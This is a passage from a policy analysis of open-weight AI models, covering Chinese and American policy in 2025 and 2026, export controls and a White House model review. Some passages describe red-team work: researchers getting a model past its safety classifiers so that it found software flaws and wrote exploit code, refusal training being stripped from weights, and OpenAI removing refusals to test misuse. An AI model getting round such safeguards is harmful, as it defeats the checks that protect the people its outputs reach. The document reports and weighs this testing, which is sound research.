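R1 changed the behaviour of other Chinese companies more visibly. Hugging Face (2026) reports that Baidu went from no releases on the site in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent each published eight to nine times as much as before. Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, although its chief executive had been one of China's best-known defenders of closed models.

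### Why the laboratories published

Chinese companies had good reasons to publish model weights even without instruction from the state. A foreign developer may hesitate to send data to an unfamiliar company in Hangzhou but will happily test its model on a private machine, so free weights bring attention that a hosted service would not. Liang told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that DeepSeek lost little by publishing, and that it earned the company respect and helped it attract engineers. He also thought secrecy would give a company only a temporary advantage.

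Attention can also attract investors. By December 2025, Moonshot was worth about $4 billion and Z.ai about $5.6 billion, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Both companies had released strong models that summer, though their valuations also reflected general enthusiasm for AI.

A shortage of chips also gave DeepSeek a reason to publish its models. Liang had said that the American embargo on advanced chips, not money, was the company's main problem. In February 2025 DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments for its programming interface for almost three weeks because it lacked the servers to meet demand. A company that cannot serve all its customers gives up little revenue by letting others run its model. This reason depends on the supply of chips and not directly on rank, so if DeepSeek obtained many more chips, it would have more to lose by publishing even if its models were no closer to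 the best American ones.

Alibaba is China's largest cloud provider and rents out the computers on which people run models. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes Alibaba's openness as an infrastructure strategy, in which it offers Qwen models in many sizes for developers to build into other products. Spolsky's argument about complements fits Alibaba well but hardly fits DeepSeek, which has no cloud business.

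Several flagship Chinese models stayed closed in 2025. ByteDance did not release the weights of the main models behind its popular Doubao chatbot. Alibaba published the weights of its then-largest Qwen3 model in April but withheld those of the bigger Qwen3-Max in September. Tencent's Hunyuan-T1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.0 were available only as hosted services. All four companies had popular apps or cloud services through which they could sell access to their models, and there is no sign that Beijing pressed them to publish the weights.

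As the models that companies did publish improved, their licences became more permissive. DeepSeek released V3 with restrictions and, within a month, R1 without them. Alibaba put the whole Qwen3 family under the permissive Apache licence after limiting some Qwen2.5 models. The popular claim predicts that licences become more restrictive as developers approach the frontier. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that the success of permissive models put pressure on other developers to offer similar terms. Chinese laboratories were competing for users with one another as well as with OpenAI, and a restrictive licence would have sent users to another free model.

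### What the state wanted, and whether it led

The Chinese government had favoured open technology for years before R1. Its 2017 AI development plan promoted open source as a way for universities, companies and the state to pool their work, and its 2021 five-year plan also endorsed open source. The foreign ministry made support for open source part of China's diplomacy in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. An action plan of July 2025 repeated that support and emphasised every country's equal right to develop AI. In August 2025 the cabinet published a policy for spreading AI through the economy, which encouraged universities to count open-source contributions alongside papers when judging academics.

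These documents show two of Beijing's motives. The first is to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers by pooling knowledge at home. This became more important after the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022 and after many Chinese laboratories had started by building on Meta's Llama. The second is to win influence by sharing models abroad. Chinese officials contrast their openness with American chip controls and closed models, and they have offered open models to African governments as development aid.

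Outsiders infer a third motive, which is to push down the prices that American companies can charge. This is plausible because free models compete with paid ones. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% in June 2025, though it also faced cheaper American competitors. But a foreign government would gain from falling American prices whether or not it had planned them, so the price cuts are weak evidence of its intention.

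Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, writes that China has "opted to go all in" on open source. Luong describes a feedback loop in which cheap, open models attract users, whose experience improves the next models, which attract more users. The loop exists, but the quoted claim treats the Chinese government and Chinese companies as one actor, when the companies made their own decisions. Meinhardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek had succeeded with little or no direct state support. Government mostly helped open models indirectly, through engineering education, research funding and computing infrastructure, although some local governments had begun to pay for open-source projects specifically.

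The Chinese state took the lead in promoting open source in general but followed companies on open weights. Alibaba published its first Qwen weights in August 2023 and DeepSeek released its first models that November, well before either company had political attention. The most specific official encouragement came in the summer of 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 had shown that open models could bring China prestige. Xi praised open-source AI a year later.

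Beijing kept control over AI services while it promoted open models. Since August 2023, companies that offer AI services to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules, and many must register their models first. These rules do not cover the publication of weights. In September 2025, a state-backed standards committee warned in its revised AI safety framework that criminals could adapt open models for harmful purposes. That December, Meinhardt and colleagues did not expect policy to change soon, but thought that a serious incident could change it quickly.

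### How many people use Chinese models

By Lambert and Brand's count, Chinese language models overtook American ones in total downloads from Hugging Face in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. The count began as part of Lambert's campaign for more American investment in open models, but others agree that China leads.

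Estimates of the Chinese share differ. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the often-quoted 17.1% for the year to August 2025. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* took a figure of 44.2% from the same project, and Hugging Face put the share at 41%.

| Source | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | New models, credited to whoever uploaded them | 17.1% | 15.8% |
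| The Decoder | Popular new models | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Lambert and Brand | Language models from major developers, all downloads since November 2023 | 56% | 35% |

Much of the difference comes from who is credited with a download. Volunteers often compress a Qwen or Llama model so that it runs on a laptop, then upload the result. In the first row of the table, downloads of the compressed version count for the volunteer, and unaffiliated users and international groups make up 57.6% of the total. They make up only 21.1% in The Decoder's figures, which probably credit the original developer. The Decoder's figures also imply about 6.1 billion downloads, nearly three times what Longpre and colleagues counted for all years after removing repeats. China's lead over the United States is 1.3 percentage points by the first method and 16 by the second.

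Download counts are a poor measure of use. Automated software tests may fetch the same small model thousands of times, while a company that downloads a large model once and serves a million customers adds only one download. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as six rival developers combined. When Lambert and Brand compared models of similar size, two large American ones, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, did exceptionally well, and recent models from DeepSeek and Z.ai did poorly.

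On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, the Chinese share of open-model traffic rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in 14 months. Longpre and colleagues distrust this source because its users are a narrow group who often go there for models they can't easily get elsewhere.

Counts of the models derived from Qwen vary for similar reasons. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 in March 2026, or over 200,000 including every model that carries a Qwen tag. Constellation Research reports that Hugging Face's August count of just over 150,000 was 2.6 times Meta's total. New derivatives at the reported rate of 180 to 210 a day would account for most of the increase since March. Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba itself claimed more than 300,000 derivatives and 3 billion downloads in six months. About half of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, so many derivatives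 have hardly any users.

*Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* (Kaffee and Longpre, 2025) argues that these numbers still matter because popular open models shape which languages software supports and which technical defaults developers adopt. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* makes a similar case but concedes that downloads are not revenue. That is a serious limitation for Alibaba's shareholders, but it matters less to a government seeking influence. By all these measures, developers around the world now often start with a Chinese model.

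### Free weights and paid clouds

The law professor Chinmayi Sharma thinks this popularity will create dependence. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) compares it with Huawei's expansion in telecommunications. In this account, China gives the weights away, sells related computing services and gains customers who find it hard to leave. There are early signs of this. Huawei has advertised DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa, and Meinhardt and colleagues note that Singapore's decision to build its national model on Qwen may bring Alibaba's cloud more business across Southeast Asia.

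The comparison is weak in one respect, because anyone can copy a weight file, unlike a Huawei base station. Microsoft and Amazon offered R1 from their own data centres within ten days of its release. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions that Chinese censors suppress, then published the result. In these cases American companies earned the hosting revenue, and DeepSeek got only publicity.

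But hosting a large model takes powerful hardware. R1 has 671 billion weights, which fill about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A standard server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, so R1 doesn't fit on one without further compression. A university in Nairobi can run a small Qwen model on a laptop, but it would probably have to rent computers to run R1, and a Chinese provider might make the best offer. Sharma's argument is therefore strongest for large models in countries with few data centres, and weak for Europe and the United States, where customers have plenty of other hosts.

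If free weights increase sales of Chinese cloud services, Alibaba would still have a reason to publish its weights after its models became the best in the world. By Spolsky's argument, the same would be true of any company that rents out computers.

### The American plan

American investors reacted to R1 on 27 January, a week after its release. American shares lost more than $1 trillion that day, as Meyer (2025) reported in Fortune. Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. According to DW, Trump told Republican members of Congress the same day that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" and that American industry had to concentrate on winning.

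On 23 July, the administration set out its policy in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which has a section on encouraging open models. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces that section. In the plan's introduction, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a matter of national security, an aim that might have been expected to lead the government to guard its country's weights.

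The White House gave four reasons for promoting open models. Start-ups can use them without depending on one supplier. Businesses and government offices with sensitive data can run them without sending that data to anyone. Researchers need access to weights for rigorous experiments. Finally, open models could become the world's standard in some industries and in academic research, which gives them "geostrategic value", so the White House said America needs leading open models "founded on American values". The first three reasons would apply to a country of any rank, and only the fourth concerns rivalry. The section does not mention China or DeepSeek.

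The section recommended modest measures, mostly encouragement with a little funding. Officials were to help create a market in which start-ups and academics could buy computing power without long contracts, much as traders buy commodities for immediate or later delivery. They were also to expand a programme that gives researchers access to private companies' computers, models and data. NTIA, which a year earlier had advised the government to monitor open models, was to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them. The section set no budget and let each developer decide whether to publish its models.

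The plan also called for stronger controls on chip exports to China. This is compatible with promoting open models, because the people who run them still need chips.

### gpt-oss and the American revival

On 5 August OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger model nearly matched o4-mini, one of the company's cheaper paid models, and could run on a single powerful chip. The smaller model needed only 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI echoed the White House's point about values, saying that open American models would help spread "democratic AI rails".

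The Action Plan did not cause the release two weeks later, because OpenAI had already promised an open model in March. According to VentureBeat, its chief executive, Sam Altman, made that promise after admitting in a public question session, soon after R1's release, that he had been on the "wrong side of history" about openness. The timing suggests that he was responding to competition from DeepSeek. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, stresses that OpenAI kept its most valuable technology secret. Two days after gpt-oss, it released GPT-5, a much stronger model with a large lead over free models, as a hosted service only. In the terms of the earlier worked example, OpenAI published only where its lead was small.

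Before publishing, OpenAI also tested how dangerous the larger model could become by retraining it on biology and hacking data, as an attacker might, and removing its tendency to refuse. The model still did not reach the level that the company classes as high risk. Three independent groups of experts reviewed the method. The result gave OpenAI a reason to publish that was unrelated to competitive rank, and it would have given a government worried only about hazard the same reason not to restrict the model.

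Compared with Chinese models, gpt-oss-120b ranked higher on standard tests than on human preference. Meinhardt and colleagues found 22 Chinese releases above it in the December 2025 ranking by human preference. Only three of the Chinese models in the same list scored higher than it on Artificial Analysis's index of standard tests.

Other Americans were trying to rebuild the country's position. Lambert's ATOM Project, which began that August, called for American laboratories with enough chips to train leading open models. Ten days after the gpt-oss release, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed a combined $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, for fully open models for scientists. About half of this was direct federal funding, though the amount was tiny compared with what a frontier laboratory spends. Reflection raised $2 billion from private investors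 in October. Meta, however, was moving away from open models. A week after the Action Plan, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it published.

### Did Washington loosen because it had fallen behind?

The fourth prediction was that a state would loosen its policy after falling behind. The United States fell behind in open weights and then endorsed them, as predicted, but a change of president in between could also explain the shift.

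| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | The Republican platform promises to repeal Biden's executive order on AI |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 puts China ahead in open-model quality |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order, and DeepSeek publishes R1 |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump orders officials to write an AI plan within 180 days |
| 27 January 2025 | American share prices fall |
| 23 July 2025 | The Action Plan endorses open weights |
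| Late July 2025 | Chinese models pass American ones in total downloads |

Republicans had promised the repeal six months before Trump carried it out on the day of R1's release, so R1 can't explain it. Trump had also ordered the new plan before the market panic. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, cited R1 as a reason for deregulation, but deregulation had already begun. The administration later decided not to enforce the Diffusion rule, but that decision concerned chips far more than weights.

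The endorsement of open weights is harder to explain by the election alone. Some of the new officials already favoured openness. J. D. Vance, who became vice-president, had argued as a senator in March 2024 that open-source AI was the remedy for political bias in the big companies' models, an argument unrelated to China's position. Yet Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the plan's support for open models unexpected. Some officials worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge, and the administration had seemed likely to continue Biden's efforts to keep technology from China. Meinhardt and colleagues think R1 and the Chinese models that followed strengthened the advocates of openness, though they accept that some of the change was already under way.

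The same shock moved others toward restriction. Two days after the market fell, the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban the import and export of AI technology between the United States and China. It would have stopped Americans from using DeepSeek's weights and from sharing their own. The bill did not become law, but it shows that falling behind can prompt more than one policy response.

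The new administration would probably have spoken favourably of open models even without R1. It would have been less likely to describe leading open models as a national need, because the United States had them until DeepSeek-V3. Washington's move in 2025 from monitoring open weights to encouraging them therefore gives the fourth prediction some support, though there was little to loosen because it had never restricted their publication.

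The claim as a whole fits 2025 less well, because China and the United States promoted open models at the same time, and on any single measure one of them was ahead. It fits both countries only if China is ranked by its best models overall and the United States by its open ones. A defender could argue that governments focus on the measure where they trail, but nearly every country trails on some measure. If the theory lets each government choose its own measure, it would be hard to predict when any of them will restrict model weights.

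## 2026: the United States limits access to its strongest models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to sell to the public. The company itself decided to limit access to a small number of organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software under a programme called Project Glasswing. By the end of June the US government had barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models and asked OpenAI to hold back its latest one.

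| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected organisations |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on advanced AI |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected organisations |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreigners to use either model, and Anthropic switches both off |
| 26 June | The department lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 |
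| 30 June | The department lifts its controls on Fable 5, which returns the next day |
| Early August | The White House finishes a framework for reviewing new models |
| 19 November | A rule on remote use of advanced chips takes effect |

### The June directive

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable less than three months after it had thought no existing safeguard was good enough. In Fable, smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange and block anything that looks like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who gets slightly past them is still some way from anything dangerous. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted defenders of computer networks.

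The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic on a Friday evening. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

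Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a problem. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law.

The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable to find several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models found the same flaws. One of them was Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a company that usually publishes its models' weights. Anthropic also reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, the finding would have failed the test NTIA proposed in 2024, because it showed no danger beyond what existing tools already posed.

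Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and officials may instead have been worried that someone would extend the bypass. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from Mythos, so a way past them matters even if the first people to use it find nothing new.

Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more ordinary programming work. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster reports of misuse and computing power for tests. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. One of the scale's four criteria is how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, which amounts to marginal risk.

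The Commerce Department never explained which of these steps had satisfied it, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only that his office had worked with Anthropic to approve the model and "strengthen America's leadership in AI".

OpenAI got no such letter. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, first offered GPT-5.6 only to a few government-vetted customers. OpenAI called this a short-term step, and by October it was selling the more advanced GPT-6 Astra. The episode suggests that after 12 June the administration could get a company to limit access just by asking.

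### Is using a model an export?

The directive relied on a new reading of export law, under which the Commerce Department treated the use of a model from abroad as an export of the model. If an engineer in Toronto sends a question to a model in Virginia, for example, only text crosses the border and the weights stay in Virginia.

American law also treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The dispute is over whether letting someone use a model counts as releasing it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reading stretches the rule considerably. A Fable user never sees the weights, the design or the code. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it.

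BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, this applied only if the software stayed on the American server and the foreign user received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Cloud companies had relied on this advice for years.

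The government's best reply is that a rival can copy some of a model's ability without its weights by collecting enough of its answers and training another model on them, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. American rules don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program inside the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can work back from it to something like its source code. The comparison is useful but probably understates the problem, because reverse engineering is slow and difficult, whereas DeepSeek made six useful small models in 2025 by training them on R1's answers.

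Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another theory, that a single answer could be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. This would avoid the argument about release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But the letter named the two models, not particular answers.

The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, yet oddly applied the licence requirement to every foreigner. Mayer Brown thinks the reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

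Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew its controls on Fable a week later, before any ruling settled the matter. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would explicitly let BIS regulate remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS does not currently have this power, though legislators sometimes write a law just to remove doubt.

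The directive would have been hard to apply to an open model because export rules exempt published software and technology. The same was true of BIS's January 2025 rule, which controlled closed weights.

### What the November rule covers

The rule that took effect on 19 November covers computing power, so it did not make the June theory permanent. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in data centres outside China, which let them use hardware that nobody could legally ship to them. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

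The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ H100s}$$

This is less than 1% of the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger site, but it is enough to train a model like DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. A company renting 760 of them could repeat the training in roughly five months.

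A company cannot avoid the limit by splitting its work among connected sites, because BIS adds together data centres that share their workloads. Morrison Foerster notes that operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, and that BIS is accepting comments until 19 January.

The rule narrows the earlier advice about remote access but does not overturn it. It covers a Chinese company that rents a thousand H100s in Malaysia, but not one that pays for answers from a hosted American model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as closing a loophole in existing chip controls.

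BIS tightened its chip controls in the same regulation that removed the only control it had ever written for model weights. There is a practical case for that choice. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) argues that once weights are public, export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate because they are physical goods and can't be copied like files.

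### A review for closed models only

The executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine powerful models before release. The White House finished it by 1 August and showed it to executives from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended such briefings.

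Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, but does not define "state-of-the-art" or the risk. Developers can submit a model for review for up to 30 days before release, during which they must store it securely, limit their employees' access and keep detailed logs. Fortune (2026) adds that the government wants versions close to launch, and that a mixed group of officials, rather than a single agency, will run the review.

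In early December, the best American model was about three months ahead of the best Chinese one, measured by public release dates. Delaying every new American model by the full 30 days would cut that lead by about a third, although the companies would still have the models internally.

Analysts disagree about whether the review is voluntary. Just Security points out that the executive order does not create compulsory licensing, and that the president could not have created it without authority from Congress. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already made much the same argument about the executive order in June, after the government acted against Fable and GPT-5.6.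 A developer who had seen Anthropic lose its main product for almost three weeks would hesitate to refuse to take part.

Open models are exempt from the US frontier model review. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as applying to American companies' models. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the framework explicitly leaves open models unrestricted after their release. Chinese developers would have been unlikely to submit their models anyway.

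Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration wants more American open models after the recent excitement about Chinese ones. Some people told Fortune that the exemption could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. It gives them a small reason to publish their weights, because doing so avoids a month's delay.

The exemption may not last. According to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, officials told the companies at the 4 August meeting that they were considering extending the review to open weights. A voluntary review would be far from a ban, but it would be the first time under this system that the government had asked American developers to show it open models before publishing them.

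It is hard to know what happened next because the framework was kept secret. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, so the largest companies could prepare for rules that others hadn't seen. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that remained unanswered, including which models the framework covered.

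### Who wants limits on open weights

Fable shows why some people want limits. Its classifiers run separately on Anthropic's servers, so a downloaded copy would not include them. The copy would have only its refusal training, which users can often undo, so anyone with Fable's weights would have something close to Mythos. Anthropic also responded to the Amazon report by adding a classifier within three weeks, which it couldn't have done for copies on other people's computers.

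The argument applies to models as strong as Mythos, and no American company had published one. Limiting weaker models would do much less good. If a Chinese company publishes an equally strong model three months later, an American limit provides only three months for repairs.

Companies that sell hosted access would benefit from limits on free models, which compete with theirs. Anthropic wants the rules for reviewing models to be law and to apply equally to all frontier developers. If Congress took that literally, it would end the exemption for open models. Anthropic has good safety reasons for its position, but a competitor that gives its model away would have to bear the cost of review, which it now avoids.

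Nvidia and Microsoft, by contrast, have written letters defending open weights. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft rents out the computers, so both gain when models are cheap. But Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, and in November 2025 the two companies said they would invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic. Limits on open weights would raise the value of these investments in closed models, so the letters can't be dismissed as simple self-interest, though selling chips and cloud services is a much larger business for both companies.

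Amazon has even more mixed interests. It has invested in Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud, it develops the best American open model, and its researchers wrote the report that led to Fable's shutdown.

Brookings and Just Security, which don't sell models or chips, have also published arguments against limits. The Just Security essay on open-source AI also argues that popular open models set technical defaults around the world. If American developers stopped publishing open models, most of those defaults would come from China. Stratfor warned in June that limits on the release and export of closed models could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies win foreign customers.

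That warning seems to apply more strongly to open weights than to closed models. A customer who lost Fable in June could use another American model the same evening. Someone who needs to run a model on private machines has fewer American choices, and the best models available for that are already Chinese.

### Keeping Chinese models out

Some officials and legislators want to stop Americans from using Chinese open models. This differs from limiting what American companies publish, and it could even encourage those companies to publish more, because businesses that gave up Qwen or Kimi would need a replacement.

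An interviewee told Axios in August that this was "an access and procurement fight", still under negotiation and separate from the review. Procurement is the easier part because the government chooses what it buys. Members of both parties introduced a bill in June 2025 to bar federal agencies from using AI from China and other adversaries.

A ban on private use would be much harder to defend. The president can use emergency powers to restrict foreign technology, and the 2019 order that the *Harvard Law Review* essay found unsuitable for controlling Fable was written for imports. But those powers don't cover "informational materials", which may include weights. Two federal judges relied on that limit in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok. Congress later passed a law against TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, mainly because the app collected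 Americans' data for a company under Chinese control. A downloaded model sends no data to its developer, so that reasoning does not apply to it.

A ban would mainly protect American developers from having to compete with a free model. It would do little to stop criminals, who would keep their copies, but it might protect a hospital from a model with a hidden flaw if officials suspected the flaw.

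### What Congress could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, notes that BIS issued its chip rule amid predictions that Congress would closely scrutinize chips reaching China.

Congress could supply the legal authority that the June directive may have lacked. But bills that have not passed by 3 January lapse and would have to be reintroduced, and President Trump would have to sign any bill unless two thirds of each house overrode his veto. To write a licensing law for frontier models, legislators would also have to decide openly whether to exempt published weights, which the White House has so far decided in private.

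### Rank, danger or lobbying

The second prediction was that leading states restrict the release of model weights. The United States still does not strictly fit it, because in December 2026 no federal rule stops an American company from publishing its weights. The government instead restricted hosted access to models whose developers had no plans to publish the weights.

A looser version of the thesis fits better. The United States tightened control over closed models, where it leads, and left open ones alone, where it trails China by about three months. But a wish to protect the American lead does not explain the tighter control over closed models well. A company that sells hosted access keeps its weights and earns money from foreigners, so switching off Fable for a customer in Norway protected very little. Some of the lead is lost through distillation, but a government worried about that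 would have wanted limits on bulk copying.

Events in June also come close to the test suggested by the earlier worked example, in which the danger changes but the lead does not. Between 12 and 30 June, the United States' lead over China barely changed, Fable's safeguards improved, and the government lifted its controls. A government worried about danger would do this, but Anthropic's other promises and the embarrassment the shutdown caused everyone involved could also explain the decision. The focus on foreigners looks more like rivalry than safety, because an American criminal with Fable is just as dangerous as a foreign one. But the Commerce Department was using export law, which gave it no obvious way to keep Americans from using the model.

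Danger doesn't explain the exemption well, because the reported text exempts open models however capable they are, including a future one as good at hacking as Mythos. Officials can fairly argue that the American open models of 2026 add little risk when stronger Chinese ones are free to download, but that argument supports exempting only weak models.

Competition with China explains the exemption better, and it fits the White House's 2025 plan, which said it wanted leading American open models. Lobbying probably pushed the same way, but its effect is hard to see. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were present, yet their closed models are the ones under review, while most small open developers were absent and got the exemption. If lobbying was decisive, it more likely came from chip and cloud companies, but the framework's secrecy would conceal any evidence of that. The constitutional problem with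 requiring permission to publish may also have mattered, though less for a voluntary review.

Danger therefore seems to explain the policy on closed models, and rivalry the policy on open ones. What officials do with the August proposal to extend the review could test this. If they extend it after an American open model overtakes the Chinese ones, with no new evidence of harm, the American lead would be the better explanation. If they extend it while American open models are still behind, because one of them has turned out to be dangerous, that would be the clearest American case of danger leading to restriction.

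## 2026: China drafts export controls on its leading models

In the summer of 2026, while the White House was exempting open models from its review, officials in Beijing were asking Chinese companies how to limit foreign access to their models. The draft rules Beijing published in October cover the most capable Chinese models, but a company that publishes its weights gets much easier terms than one that sells them privately to a foreign customer.

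### Consultations and a speech

The talks began in June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. China's commerce ministry led them, and the state planning agency took part. Officials spoke with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The only known written proposal came from a round table of legal scholars and had no official standing.

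Journalists reported in July that Chinese officials had discussed export controls on AI models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says the officials discussed limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including some that companies had not yet released. The limits could cover both open-weight and closed models, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) notes that officials also consulted chip companies.

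President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, during these talks. In his speech he praised open source as a historic opportunity and also called for AI to remain under control. Four days later the Financial Times reported that his government was considering export limits. *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?* (Yuyuan Tantian, 2026) dates the start of the drafting to the first half of the year. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account run by the state broadcaster, so it reflects what Beijing wants people to think, but it is probably fairly reliable on dates. If the date is right, officials were already working on controls when Xi praised open source. He could support both as long as the controls left room for open release.

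Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng who joined the discussions, told Yuyuan Tantian that officials kept revising the draft's technical limits as the industry developed, and that the October text reflected many of the companies' requests. Yuyuan Tantian is a state media account, so it has good reason to describe the process as friendly. Still, the October text is much milder than the strictest option from the summer, because it doesn't bar any open model from export merely for being capable.

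### A draft list and a duty already in force

On 16 October, in Announcement No. 48, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of restricted exports: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biotechnology (Ministry of Commerce, 2026). The catalogue, first issued in 2001, lists technologies that companies may not export at all or may export only with a licence. The public had until 15 November to comment. The proposals have no legal force until the ministries adopt a final list.

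The announcement also created a duty that applied from the day of publication. Companies must register with the commerce ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies, and this duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It applies when:

- a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by assigning a patent;
- a company licenses technology in China for use abroad;
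- the technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign person or company;
- the ministry has told companies to register some other kind of transfer.

Exports already under way are also covered. The form records the technology's sender, recipient, destination, purpose and value. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and the announcement contains no instruction to wait for approval.

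Leonhard Xu of the Berlin consultancy Sinolytics stresses in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce Uncertainty* (2026) that an export control is usually not an export ban. The ministries want to ban exports of 14 of the technologies and require a licence for the other 26. For example, the commerce ministry said in its answers to journalists (2026) on the same day that the ban would cover AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, while AI technology that helps people find software flaws would need a licence.

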